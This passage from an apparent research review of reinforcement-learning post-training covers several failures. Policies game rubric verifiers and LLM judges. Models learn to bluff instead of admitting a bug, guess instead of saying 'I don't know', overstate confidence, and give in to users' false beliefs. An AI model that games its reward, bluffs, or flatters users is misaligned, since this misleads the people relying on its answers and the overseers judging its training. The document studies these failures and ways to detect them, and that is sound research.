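| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1%, 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak medical run, about two-thirds of the new credit was for criteria that no panel judge considered met. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed almost the same path, so the problem wasn't limited to small policies.

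The policy writes new answers at every test, so some criteria gain credit by chance, and these make up more of the new credit once real progress slows. The rising rate therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of the policy's total improvement was false. The panel's average reward is a clearer measure of improvement. In the weak medical run, it rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. Training against the weak verifier improved the policy for the first half of the run, but the verifier's reward kept rising after the improvement had stopped.

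Results on an outside test, HealthBench, support this account. The test consists of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and GPT-4.1 graded the policies' answers. The score of the policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain. The policy trained with the strong verifier finished at 0.316, close to its peak.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a requirement. In 35%, the verifier credited something the answer had only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A better verifier seems to make fewer mistakes of the same kinds, which leaves a policy similar weaknesses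 to exploit.

The panel is more persuasive as a check on GPT-4o-mini, the weak verifier, than on gpt-oss-120b, the strong one. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, the panel's members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, while gpt-oss-120b scored 80 and GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. When gpt-oss-120b disagrees with the panel, it may therefore sometimes be right. Mahmoud and colleagues call the panel a stronger reference, not ground truth, and acknowledge that its members may share errors with the verifiers. They also trained each configuration only once.

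### The same panel without the rubric

So far the panel had used the same rubrics as the training verifiers. Mahmoud and colleagues also had the same three models compare answers from the starting model and the trained policy. For this comparison, the three models had no rubric and rated each answer on five qualities and then overall.

In the strong medical run, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without them, it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. These are the panel's ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

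| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The same models gave both verdicts, so the reversal came from a change in the criteria they applied. Adding a fourth model to the panel would probably not have revealed the problem if that model had also used the rubrics.

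But the instructions without a rubric favoured the starting model, whose answers were about a third as long. The judges were told to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but different instructions might have produced a smaller reversal. The strong verifier still did better than the weak one by this standard. With the strong verifier, the overall rating fell by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with the weak one.

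### What to include and what to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused the reversal by rewarding what an answer included much more than what it avoided. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style, carried 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria for avoiding something, such as false claims or invented details, carried 8.6%.

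This imbalance is easy to create by accident. Someone writing a rubric for a question about anaemia can list the symptoms, tests and treatments a good answer should mention, but can't list every false statement an answer might contain. Suppose a policy adds a paragraph with one required fact and two errors. Unless the rubric has a criterion that covers the errors, even a perfect verifier would give the paragraph a positive reward, because it would credit the fact without penalising the errors.

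The policy changed as this explanation predicts. Over training, the importance-weighted share of inclusion criteria that its answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

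The effect was weaker when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the analysis on HealthBench, where avoidance criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. The overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24 points. This fits the explanation, but HealthBench differs from the training rubrics in other ways, and the policy was not trained on it. A direct test would require training policies on rubrics with different balances of criteria, which they leave for later work.

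### Adding up the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to how the verifier's marks become a reward. Most rubric rewards are a weighted sum, so an answer can make up for one missing criterion by meeting others. A reply to a worried parent might leave out the advice to seek urgent care and recover the lost points with reminders about rest and fluids.

The experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured two scores on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each question's full list of criteria, much like the training reward. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both. Training with summed criteria raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When told that a baby had a fever, the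 trained policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case.

Small edits to the starting model's answers showed where the incentive came from. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test made almost no difference. The team could measure all of this before training a policy.

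The proposed remedy, ProRubric, uses protocol-level rubrics. A language model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups that correspond to stages of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding what the patient should do next. An answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the credit. If $q_i$ is 1 when an answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, the reward is

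$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Suppose a rubric has a single group of three equally weighted criteria, which the policy meets independently with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Under a summed reward, raising any of these probabilities by 0.1 adds 0.033 to the expected reward. Under the grouped reward, raising an easy criterion from 0.9 to 1.0 adds only 0.018, while raising the hard one from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.081. The grouped reward therefore gives more credit for improving on the criterion the policy usually misses.

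The next table compares several rewards, averaged over three training runs each.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Summed criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Summed criteria, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Summed criteria plus one on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
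| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Protocol-level rubrics plus one on appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness and also raised coverage. Shortening answers alone recovered almost nothing, so length wasn't the main cause. But having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score worked just as well, without groups or failure clauses. In medicine, the benefit seems to come from no longer summing separate criteria, and the protocol structure seems to add little. The structure helped more in science, where ProRubric recovered 7.5 points and the simpler alternatives recovered at most 3.2.

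The results are also consistent with Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. Adding one criterion for a direct, relevant answer suited to the user recovered 8.2 points, even though the reward was still a sum. That criterion closely resembles what the appropriateness score measures, so the comparison favors it, but the gain still suggests that the original rubrics lacked something important. Combining the criterion with ProRubric worked best, as expected if the missing criteria and the summing both did harm.

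None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the starting model's level. ProRubric still adds up the groups, so a policy can make up for failing one stage by doing well on another. The policy trained with it also still gave answers more than three times as long as the starting model's. A strong KL penalty brought appropriateness back to 53.6, but coverage then rose by less than two points because the policy had hardly changed.

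### Errors that judges share

Panels seem to offer more protection than a single reference judge, but only insofar as their members make different mistakes. Researchers estimate how much independent evidence $n$ judges provide from $\bar{\rho}$, the average correlation between their errors:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

The effective number of judges equals the actual number if their errors are unrelated, and 1 if they always make the same errors.

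Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested versions of GPT, Claude and Grok as judges on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Some of this overlap could come from mistakes in the benchmark. Each judge disagreed with the official label on only about 30 pairs, so a dozen wrong labels would make three good judges appear to make the same dozen errors.

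Smaller open-weight judges made more errors but shared few of them with the leading models. Adding five of these smaller judges to a panel of six leading models doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, slightly below the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so a more independent panel isn't always more accurate.

Shared errors also make a recipe's lead look more certain than it is. If ten judges each compare two recipes on the same 100 prompts, the team has 1,000 votes but only 100 independent comparisons. Hossain and colleagues found that counting every vote separately produced a statistically significant difference in up to 28% of comparisons where a test that counted prompts did not. A team can avoid this by averaging the votes on each prompt before testing the difference.

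Kohli (2026) reached a similar result in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they matched the human majority only 90.9% of the time. The best single judge roughly equalled the panel on one dataset and beat it on two others, but a team needs human labels to identify that judge.

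Choosing judges from different model families helps, but how much is uncertain. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. The study's panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but it still outperformed each of its members. Hossain and colleagues found no benefit from mixing families on one of their datasets, where judges from different families shared slightly more errors than judges from the same family.

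These studies measured errors on fixed collections of answers. Training pushes a policy toward answers that its judge overrates, and even judges that usually disagree may all overrate those answers. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tests this by training policies against Qwen judges of three sizes and checking the results with a Llama judge. Exploits learned against the two larger judges partly worked on the Llama judge, but those learned against the smallest hardly worked. Perhaps a policy can exploit a poor judge with a trick that works on no other, but needs a more widely convincing one to exploit a good judge. The results cover only a few small judges, but they fit what happened to GPT-4.1 in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

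### What a second judge protects against

A separate judge protects best against quirks specific to the training judge or its close relatives. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model from ByteDance's Doubao family supplied the training reward. The policy trained on summed criteria lost 8.2 points on appropriateness when another Doubao model judged it, and 28.1 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged it on the same kind of test. A team using the related judge might have accepted the smaller loss because that judge also reported a 17.7-point gain in coverage. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, the gain was 5.5 points.

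A reference judge from another model family is therefore worth having, and checking its scores throughout training can reveal when a weak training judge has stopped being useful. But a rising reference score can't rule out an error that both judges share. Liu and colleagues found such an error by reading answers that the gold judge had scored highly.

If the rubric is incomplete, the reference judge needs to assess something the rubric leaves out. Removing the rubric allows this, but it also makes the verdict depend more on how the judge weighs different qualities. In science, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two judges compare the starting model with the policy trained on summed criteria, without showing them a rubric. With ties and inconsistent verdicts excluded, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the starting model 90.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 1.2%. When asked separately, DeepSeek-V4-Pro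 had identified the repetition and unnecessary material, but it judged the trained policy's more complete answers worth the extra length. A third judge could provide a majority, but the team would still have to decide how much completeness its users want.

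## Which changes in behaviour do the usual scores miss?

A model's accuracy or win rate can rise while it becomes less willing to admit ignorance, more overconfident, less varied in its answers, or quicker to give in to a user who is wrong.

### Answering questions that have no answer

Most mathematics benchmarks contain only solvable problems, so a model loses nothing by always answering. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested models on unsolvable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini made these by altering competition problems, for example by deleting a fact or making a condition vague. In one original problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers starting with 1, and the model must find that number from the average of the rest. Without the words "starting with 1", many numbers fit. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know"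 if it didn't know the answer.

Before RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a separate set of unsolvable word problems. After training on solvable problems with a right-or-wrong reward, it refused 8%. Refusals fell for all four models tested. Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the data replaced by unsolvable problems, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The arrows in this table compare training without and with the unsolvable problems.

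| Starting model | Refuses unsolvable word problems | Refuses altered competition problems | MATH-500 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 72% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 70% → 70% |

The two recipes show little or no difference on MATH-500, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 85% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When unsolvable problems made up half the data, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%. The smallest model learned to refuse only when unsolvable problems made up 30% or more of the data.

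After the same training, the two larger Qwen models also refused 94% and 99% of unanswerable factual questions, although that training used only maths problems. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But their tests include no answerable factual questions, so the models may have become reluctant to answer factual questions of any kind.

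A refusal rate needs to be reported with another measure. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proposes counting the questions each model leaves unattempted and comparing accuracy only on questions both models attempted. Otherwise, a model that starts attempting harder questions could look less accurate even if it answers the easier ones just as well.

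### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing scores 0.2 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing gives a higher average score however small the chance of being correct.

Because of this difference, GRPO discourages refusals. Suppose a group of eight answers has one right guess, five wrong guesses and two refusals. The right guess gets an advantage of +2.65, and every other answer, including the refusals, gets −0.38. The advantages sum to +0.76 for guesses and −0.76 for refusals, so the model learns to guess more.

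One remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ and a refusal still earns 0, a model with probability $p$ of being right should answer only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the cutoff is 50%, and with $\lambda = 3$ it is 75%. At a 20% chance of success and $\lambda = 1$, guessing now earns −0.6 on average. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains models with rewards of this kind. The team has to choose $\lambda$, which means deciding how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

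### Rewards that lead to bluffing

Rewarding an answer that no one checks risks rewarding bluffs. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study a model that has to say whether a Python function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and supply an input that makes the function fail, which a program can check. It can also answer "correct", which no test can confirm. The model receives a reward of $r$ for an input that does make the function fail and $b$ for every "correct", so it always receives $b$ when it bluffs by calling a buggy function "correct".

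If the model's failing inputs work with probability $p$, the average reward is $pr$ for reporting the bug and $b$ for bluffing. The model should therefore stay honest when $pr/b$ is above 1. One coding model's inputs worked 73.5% of the time before RL, so the reward for a working input had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on code, logic puzzles and mathematics problems where "I don't know" was the unchecked answer, and no run above the threshold ended in near-total bluffing.

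Just below the threshold, two reward schemes that start with the same average reward can produce opposite results. One scheme rewarded evidence that passed the check, while the other ignored the check and gave rewards at random, at the model's starting success rate. On logic puzzles with $pr/b = 0.95$, all four runs with the real check became less honest at first, then recovered and ended 68% to 85% honest. All four runs with random rewards collapsed into bluffing. The real check rewards better evidence, so $p$ can rise during training until honesty earns more reward than bluffing.

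Runs just above the threshold can also get worse before they get better. On the coding task, honesty dropped nearly to zero before recovering. Half the programs are correct, and learning to call them correct makes the model call buggy programs correct too. A team that stopped its ablation early could reject a recipe that would have produced an honest model.

More reward for reporting bugs isn't always better. At $pr/b = 3$, two coding models called correct programs correct only 45% and 52% of the time. Measuring only the share of buggy programs that the models called buggy would hide this, because a model that called every program buggy would score 100%.

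Bottman and Oblomkov also report that the threshold moves when GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation. Khatri and colleagues found that the way advantages were normalised made little difference to accuracy, so a choice that looks unimportant on mathematics problems could still affect honesty. However, Bottman and Oblomkov's models had fewer than 4 billion parameters, and the rewards were deliberately designed to favour unchecked claims.

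### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

A model can also answer every question and say how sure it is. A right-or-wrong reward ignores that statement. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome $z$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

The next table gives the average reward on a question that the model has a 20% chance of getting right. The last column doubles the penalty.

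| Response | Right-or-wrong reward | With confidence penalty | With penalty doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best guess, stated confidence 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| Best guess, stated confidence 90% | 0.20 | −0.45 | −1.10 |
| Deliberately wrong, stated confidence 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the ordinary penalty, the model does best by giving its best guess and stating its confidence honestly, as Damani and colleagues prove in general. If the penalty is doubled, the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a similar effect in practice, where models trained with some confidence rewards learned to abstain as a way of being reliably wrong.

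Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about short passages, some with the relevant passages missing, then tested it on those questions and on six other datasets.

| Training reward | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
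| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With confidence penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the trained task, the two rewards gave almost the same accuracy but very different calibration. The right-or-wrong reward appears to have reduced calibration error there too, from 0.53 to 0.37, but most of that reduction could come from the model being right more often. The model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On the other tasks, where its accuracy hardly changed, its calibration got worse.

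Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found the same problem in a different model, Qwen3-8B. GRPO raised its average confidence on AIME 2024 from about 0.88 to 0.98, and a measure of its overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362. But they disagree with Damani and colleagues about the remedy, because the reward with the confidence penalty lowered accuracy in their tests. Their own method, which rewards the answer and the confidence statement separately, matched GRPO's accuracy and beat the combined reward by 4.3 points over five mathematics benchmarks.

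The theories behind the two results are compatible. Damani and colleagues prove that the best possible policy under their reward gives up no accuracy. Ma and colleagues prove that while a model is overconfident, the updates that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. A training run may never reach the best policy, so a team using such a reward should measure both accuracy and calibration.

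RL can also fail to improve calibration because it learns only from what the model already produces. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that the starting models gave nearly all their sampled answers high probability, which left few cautious examples to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) raises the same concern about stated confidence. If a model always states 95% confidence, RL can't reward it for stating 40% until that figure appears in a sampled answer.

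Good evidence about learned rewards is scarcer. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that RL and DPO both made Qwen3-4B's calibration worse, while imitation training on the same data left it well calibrated. But some of the rejected answers in its DPO pairs were randomly chosen wrong labels and others were blank, so the experiment is a poor guide to ordinary preference data. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found that instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models were more overconfident than their base models, but instruction tuning combines several kinds of training. Lamparth and colleagues' length-penalty experiment is more useful because its recipes differed only in the penalty.

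### Better stories with less variety

A win rate compares one answer from each model, so a model that writes nearly the same story every time can still win every comparison. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers to each prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The researchers measured diversity by how far apart the answers were in meaning, using another model's numerical representations of them.

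On story prompts, an LLM judge preferred the fully trained models to the base model more than 97% of the time, while diversity fell by 63%. By one estimate, 16 stories from the base model were equivalent to about seven distinct ones, compared with fewer than three after training. A team that counted different words instead would have concluded that diversity rose, since that score went from 0.23 to 0.80 for the reasoning version of the model.

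RL was not the main cause. The next table shows the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Training stage | Reasoning version | Direct-answer version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
| RL with verifiable rewards | +4% | −5% |
| Diversity remaining | 38% | 34% |

Models trained with RL directly from the base model kept 93% of its diversity. They won only about half of the story comparisons, as expected, because their rewards had nothing to do with stories.

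Some individual effects are larger than the averages. On GSM8K, the RL stage of the direct-answer version removed 37% of the base model's diversity. Some of this kind of loss can be good, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also produces fewer different wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the fall in diversity remained on one programming test and 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

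The study shows where two training pipelines lost diversity, but it doesn't isolate the effect of changing an RL recipe. The direct-answer pipeline also began its imitation stage from the reasoning pipeline's checkpoint, so the two aren't independent. Because the RL stages used verifiable rewards, the results don't show how much diversity a policy loses when it trains against a reward model.

### Where sycophancy comes from

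Mathematics problems rarely include a user's mistaken opinion, so accuracy on them doesn't reveal sycophancy. Win rates and user votes can make sycophancy look like an improvement, as they did for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. Three papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about the role of preference training, which many researchers blame for sycophancy.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when a user states a false belief and the policy trains against a learned reward with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. Their result can be written in terms of odds, where a 30% chance of agreeing is odds of 0.3/0.7:

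$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}]}$$

One average is over the starting model's agreeing answers, and the other is over its correcting answers. Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, every agreeing answer scores half a point more than every correcting one, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The ratio is then $e$, or about 2.7, and the trained policy agrees 54% of the time. Training amplifies a habit the model already has, so if the starting model agreed only 1% of the time, the trained policy would agree less than 3% of the time.

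Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in reward to human comparisons. If annotators tend to prefer answers that agree with the user over answers that correct them, the reward model learns to score agreement higher. But a few very strong preferences for correction can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement.

To see how often reward models favour agreement with a user's false belief, researchers wrote such beliefs into factual questions and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers then increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. The same reward model can therefore make a policy more sycophantic on some questions and less on others, which an overall average would partly hide.

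In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue that most sycophancy is present before preference training begins. They tested three open model families after each training stage. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses after imitation, after preference training and in the final model.

| Test | SmolLM3 | Olmo 3 | Tülu 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drops a correct answer after a rebuttal | 53.4 → 48.0 → 42.6 | 60.5 → 63.8 → 67.9 | 50.9 → 45.1 → 45.7 |
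| Agrees with the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 → 91.7 | 79.6 → 81.8 → 93.5 | 84.8 → 92.0 → 93.5 |
| Validates the user when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 → 74.5 | 83.9 → 87.9 → 86.8 | 74.5 → 73.7 → 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Olmo 3's largest rise in agreement with opinions, 11.7 points, came later, during RL with verifiable rewards. It is unclear why rewarding correct answers would do this. The test leaves out responses that take no clear side, so one possible reason is that the model began to take sides more often.

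These results weaken the claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, but they don't refute the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe. The three families were trained with DPO or a similar method on fixed pairs of answers, while Shapira and colleagues analyse training against a reward model. Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred answers in all three families' data showed more signs of sycophancy than the rejected ones. Frontier models, which had been through preference training themselves, wrote much of the imitation data, so some of the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues attribute to imitation may have come from the preference data used to train those models.

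In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) suggest that researchers disagree partly because they measure different behaviours. The team tested 13 checkpoints on multiple-choice questions, either placing a wrong suggestion before the question or objecting after the model had answered. Every base model already gave weight to suggestions in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. But when the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Models with further training changed their answers more often than their base models did.

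That change appeared after imitation, before any preference training. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in Olmo 2. This fits Yang and colleagues' conclusion that preference training isn't necessary for sycophancy and can increase or reduce it. The two papers' results differ for base models, which often dropped correct answers in Yang and colleagues' rebuttal test. This is probably because those rebuttals offered arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues' objection gave no reason.

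Yao and colleagues also show why the usual measure, the share of answers that change, can mislead. They measure the right answer's lead over the suggested one, in log-odds, and how much the suggestion reduces it. Suppose a base model's lead is 1 and a suggestion reduces it by 2, to -1, so the answer changes. After training, the lead is 4 and the same suggestion reduces it by 3, to 1. The answer stays the same, although the suggestion had more influence. In their experiments, training made the lead much larger, so models looked more resistant to suggestions than they were.

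Even firm models often abandoned correct answers in conversation. When a user suggested a wrong option along with the question, trained models switched to it on 12% to 52% of the questions they had got right. They switched on 61% to 100% when the same suggestion came after they had answered. A team that tests only single prompts would miss most of this switching.

Together, the papers suggest that preference data can amplify sycophancy, but that it's an overstatement to blame the data for most of it. None of the papers compares RL recipes trained from the same checkpoint, so they don't show which recipe a team should choose to avoid sycophancy.

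### Evidence that RL changes little else

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that side effects may be limited. They further trained four models that already had safety and instruction training on mathematics or code, using either imitation or GRPO with verifiable rewards. They measured 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal of harmful requests, hallucination, sycophancy, bias and a stated preference for gaining power.

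| Training method | Average change | Clearly shifted | Equivalent to starting model | Uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 4.96 points | 18 of 60 | 32 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| RL with verifiable rewards | 1.53 points | 3 of 60 | 47 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The 60 results cover 15 aspects for each of four models, and "equivalent" means that any change was statistically within 5 points. All three clear shifts under RL were in Llama-3.1-8B. It became better at resisting attempts to bypass its safety training and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it hallucinated much more. The rise in hallucination fits Shi and colleagues' finding that models become more willing to answer when they shouldn't.

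This is strong evidence that RL doesn't generally damage a model's behaviour, and it should count heavily for a team choosing between imitation and RL. It is less informative about which RL recipe to choose, because Elcock and colleagues used essentially one. That recipe had a KL penalty, which ScaleRL and JustRL both leave out. Adding a strong KL penalty to imitation training for two of the models cut its average drift from 4.68 to 2.29 points, so the penalty may account for some of RL's advantage. The RL runs also used a quarter to half the learning rate of the imitation runs.

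Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose a lot, while sycophancy did not clearly shift in any of Elcock and colleagues' models. The lack of a KL penalty in Olmo 3's RL stage might help explain the difference, but the models, data and tests also differ. Elcock and colleagues ran each combination once, and they averaged the mathematics and code results, which could hide changes in opposite directions. They did not measure calibration or diversity, so their small average change doesn't conflict with the findings on either.

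### What each kind of ablation misses

Exact-answer ablations miss these changes mainly because of their prompts. Every problem has an answer, no user argues for a wrong one, and a repeated correct solution gets as much credit as a new one. However, known answers let a team measure calibration by asking the model how sure it is and comparing that with how often it is right.

A judge-based ablation can use prompts that elicit flattery and bluffing, but the judge still sees only one or two answers at a time. It can't tell how often a model is right when it claims 90% confidence, or whether the model's other stories have the same plot. The judge may also prefer the changed behaviour, because agreement and a confident tone can both win comparisons. When judges used Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics, they gave higher scores to medical answers that they rated less accurate without the rubrics.

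For some behaviours, researchers have changed one part of a recipe and measured the effect. For others, they have only compared a trained model with an earlier checkpoint, or one whole training pipeline with another.

| Behaviour | Comparison between recipes | Other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering unsolvable problems | With and without unsolvable problems in training | Fewer refusals after RL |
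| Overconfidence | Right-or-wrong reward with and without a confidence penalty | Instruction-tuned models against base models |
| Bluffing | Checked against random payment, and different payoff ratios | – |
| Loss of diversity | – | Olmo 3 before and after each stage |
| Sycophancy | – | Open models before and after each stage |

The controlled comparisons in the table all change the reward or the training data. The only algorithm setting linked to one of these behaviours is how GRPO normalises advantages, through Bottman and Oblomkov's threshold for bluffing. There is little evidence on whether changing the loss function or numerical precision makes a model flatter users more or write less varied stories.

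## Can warning signs and small human samples replace a true reward?

Few teams can afford to have a panel of frontier models or expert raters score every checkpoint of every ablation. Researchers have proposed cheaper checks, including warning signs in the training run, forecasts of reward hacking, and statistical methods that combine a judge's verdicts with a few hundred human labels.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

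Mahmoud and colleagues, who used a panel to check policies trained on rubrics, also tested a measure that needs no judge. Their self-internalization gap compares how likely the policy is to write rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric. At each checkpoint they did the following for 300 prompts:

1. They put the prompt's rubric in the policy's instructions and had the policy write ten answers.
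2. They calculated the average log-probability per token that the policy assigned to each answer with the rubric in view.
3. They removed the rubric and calculated the same figure for the same answers.
4. They subtracted the figure with the rubric from the figure without it, then averaged over all the answers.

Suppose the figures are −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it. The gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 26% less probable when the policy can't see the rubric. If the gap later narrows to −0.1, the policy has become more likely to write such answers unprompted.

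In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Two quantities that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked, coming closest to zero, within 100 steps of the panel's peak in every run. With the weak verifier, the training reward was highest at or near the final checkpoint, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. The gap and the panel's reward peaked together at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy and at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter policy. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's reward at step 400.

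The gap could also narrow because the rubric-guided answers got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues ruled this out for the weak-verifier runs by having the panel score those answers. In medicine, the scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training. Longer answers don't explain the result either. Answers grew more with the weak verifier than with the strong one, yet the gap stopped narrowing only with the weak one.

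Choosing a checkpoint by the gap instead of the training reward improved the panel reward only slightly. Across the three policy sizes, checkpoints chosen by the gap scored at most 0.13% below the best panel reward, while those chosen by the training reward scored 0.45% to 1.81% below it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration once, and they tested the gap as a signal for when to stop a run, not as a way to rank recipes.

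The gap also misses anything the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept narrowing to the end, even though the panel preferred the starting model on most prompts when judging without the rubric. Teams that train against an ordinary reward model can't use the method because they have no rubric to put in the instructions.

### Rewards on the most uncertain questions

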